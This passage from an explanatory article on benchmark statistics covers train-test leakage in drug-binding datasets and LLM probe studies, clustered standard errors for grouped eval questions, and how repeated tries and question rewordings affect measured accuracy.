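| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a published neural network | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the network of Graber and colleagues | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any information about the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

With the original data, looking up similar complexes was competitive with some published networks, and GEMS predicted binding fairly well without any information about the ligand's target. Pafnucy lost most of its advantage over the look-up method after the matches were removed.

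A subset of 144 test complexes had no close match even in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the original data and 1.367 when trained on the smaller, filtered set. Redundant training data therefore made the model worse, in addition to inflating its test score.

However, the filtered benchmark may be slightly too hard. Graber and colleagues removed a similar complex from the training data only if its binding strength was within one unit of the test complex's. Similar complexes with very different binding strengths stayed in, so most of the remaining similar examples mislead a model that relies on similarity. A filter that ignores binding strength would avoid this.

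Binding datasets can also pair the same protein with several ligands and the same ligand with several proteins. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) warns that overlap between training and test data is a problem whether it involves proteins, ligands or specific pairs. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) reorganised the database to control similarity in both proteins and ligands. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports a resulting drop of 0.10 to 0.20 in the correlation between predicted and measured binding for several published models.

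Protein families, unlike patients, have no sharp boundaries, so the analyst has to choose how similar two proteins must be to count as related. *KEPLA* (2025) compared three splits with decreasing similarity between training and test complexes, and the error rose at each step. A strict threshold is appropriate for a drug programme on an unfamiliar protein, but it makes the error estimate too high for one on a well-studied family.

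### Probes trained on language-model answers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, often to predict whether an answer is wrong. They usually sample several answers to each question, and these answers are replicates. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) calculates that with ten answers per question and a random 75% of the answers in the training set, the probability that a question leaks, with answers on both sides of the split, is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or 94.4%.

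Answers to the same question can leak information across folds even if their wording differs. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that these answers share a format and cues about the question's difficulty, so it keeps them together when choosing thresholds, calibrating probabilities, and testing. Sentences made from templates also need to be grouped. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a demographic term, such as "man" and "woman", and keeps all sentences with the same context in one fold.

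Grouping by prompt may still leave items that are related in another way split across folds. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked language models for the official identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. They kept all answers to a prompt in the same fold, but answers to different prompts can contain the same invented identifier. An answer that contains an invented identifier always counts as wrong. For one model, a classifier that saw only the identifiers reached an AUC of 0.983. It may have learned general patterns, such as which number ranges are in use, or memorised individual identifiers. The researchers also ran a version with groups defined by identifier to find out how much the shared identifiers matter.

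Related records can also make a score too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separates a pair, the training record most similar to the test record always has the opposite label. At one layer of the language model, a probe's accuracy was 24% with a random split, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 56% when pairs were kept together. The random split would therefore also be a poor guide for choosing a layer.

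### A standard error for grouped questions

When nothing is fitted, the remaining problem is the error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The ordinary standard error assumes that they are independent, so for questions that come in groups he recommends the clustered standard error, a long-established tool in the social sciences:

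SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on question i of group c, and s̄ is the average score. The triple sum runs over all pairs of different questions within the same group. If a model tends to get whole passages right or wrong, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, five on each of 200 passages, and a model answers 80% correctly. The calculation goes as follows:

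1. The variance of a single score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ordinary standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points.
2. With an ICC of 0.3, two questions on the same passage have a covariance of 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048.
3. Each passage has 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, which makes 4,000 pairs in total. Their contribution is 4,000 × 0.048 / 1,000² = 0.000192.
4. Adding this to the ordinary squared error of 0.00016 gives 0.000352. Its square root is 1.9 percentage points.

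The design effect, 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, gives the same answer. It raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.3 × √2.2 = 1.9, which widens the 95% interval from 80 ± 2.5 to 80 ± 3.7. The 1,000 questions give about as much information as 455 independent ones.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text, and MGSM translates each mathematics problem into several languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two standard errors:

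| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent information, because its questions come from fewer passages and are more strongly correlated within them. The figures imply an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.28 for MGSM, which has ten versions of each problem, and only about 0.09 for RACE-H.

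Comparisons between models need the same correction. Miller advises taking the difference between two models on each question and computing the clustered standard error of those differences. Suppose a second model answers 77% of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the questions were independent, the three-point difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points and be statistically significant. If the differences also have an ICC of 0.3, the standard error is 1.9 points and the difference is no longer significant. The ICC of the differences has to be estimated separately. It may be lower than that of the scores, because the difficulty of a passage cancels out if it is equally hard for both models.

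Software now makes these calculations routine. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for them and notes that every method it implements is decades old.

### More tries do not add questions

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Repeated tries are technical replicates of the question. Miller separates the variance of the average score into two parts:

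variance = [ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n

Here x is the model's long-run success rate on a question, σ² is the variance between tries on that question, K is the number of tries and n is the number of questions. More tries reduce only the second part.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Two tries per question reduce the total variance by a third and six tries by five ninths, but more tries can never reduce it by more than two thirds. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points for one try and 1.1 points for six. Treating the 6,000 answers as independent would wrongly give 0.6 points.

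Making the model always choose its most probable answer does not solve the problem. All tries at a question then agree, but the success rate on each question becomes 0 or 1. In a similar example from Miller, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Rewordings in Humanity's First Exam

Rewordings of a question are also related, though not necessarily as closely as repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides data on both. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, giving 3,264 answers per model.

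On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would succeed on all of 16 tries, four on each question of a family. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the probability that four tries drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a family is the product of this probability over its four questions. If a model makes one mistake in 24 tries, its single-try accuracy for that family is 96%, but the question with the mistake has a probability of only 5/15, so the family scores 33%. By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

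The single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% applies to someone who asks one question once, and the stricter score of 86% applies to someone who needs the model to be right every time. Both figures are valid, so the 86% is not a correction of the higher ones. Neither describes easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had answered wrongly.

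Gemini 4 Carbon's results were much more strongly correlated across repeated tries than across rewordings of a question. Its single-try accuracy was 95.6%. If tries on the same question were independent, it would get four out of four right on 0.956⁴, or 84%, of the questions. The actual figure was 93.8%, because repeated tries mostly gave the same result. If the four questions in a family were independent, the family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, the ICC within families was 0.09 to 0.20, so a rewording was much closer to a new question than to another try.

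Kelly and colleagues calculate most of their intervals by resampling whole families, which allows for both kinds of correlation. For Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try accuracy, the interval is ±1.7 points, whereas treating all 3,264 answers as independent would give ±0.7. The answers therefore give only as much precision as about 550 independent ones, which is close to the number of questions.

### What a benchmark should publish

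Benchmark developers should publish a group identifier for every item, because users often cannot reconstruct it later. When groupings cross, each needs its own column, such as one for the person and one for the story. These columns are for splitting the data and should not normally be used as predictors. BeyondArena removes the group column when records in a group can have different labels, so that models do not overfit to it.

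If users will fit anything to the data, the developers should also supply fixed grouped splits and say what kind of future case the splits represent. Even then, researchers may not use them. Standard splits exist for three popular drug-binding data sets, but the review of antiviral tools found little sign that researchers had widely adopted them.

Grouping also matters when developers release only part of a benchmark. Kelly and colleagues published 112 questions as 28 complete families of variants and kept the other 108 families private. If they had chosen the 112 questions at random, about half of the private questions would have had a published variant that future models could train on.

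Miller recommends stating the number of groups next to the number of questions. For CASF2016, this would mean reporting 57 proteins as well as 285 complexes, since each protein appears with five ligands. The uncertainty estimate should also account for the groups, either by using the clustered standard error or by resampling whole groups. If the developers release each model's score on every item, other researchers can calculate the uncertainty of the difference between any two models, which they cannot do from the two averages and their error bars alone.
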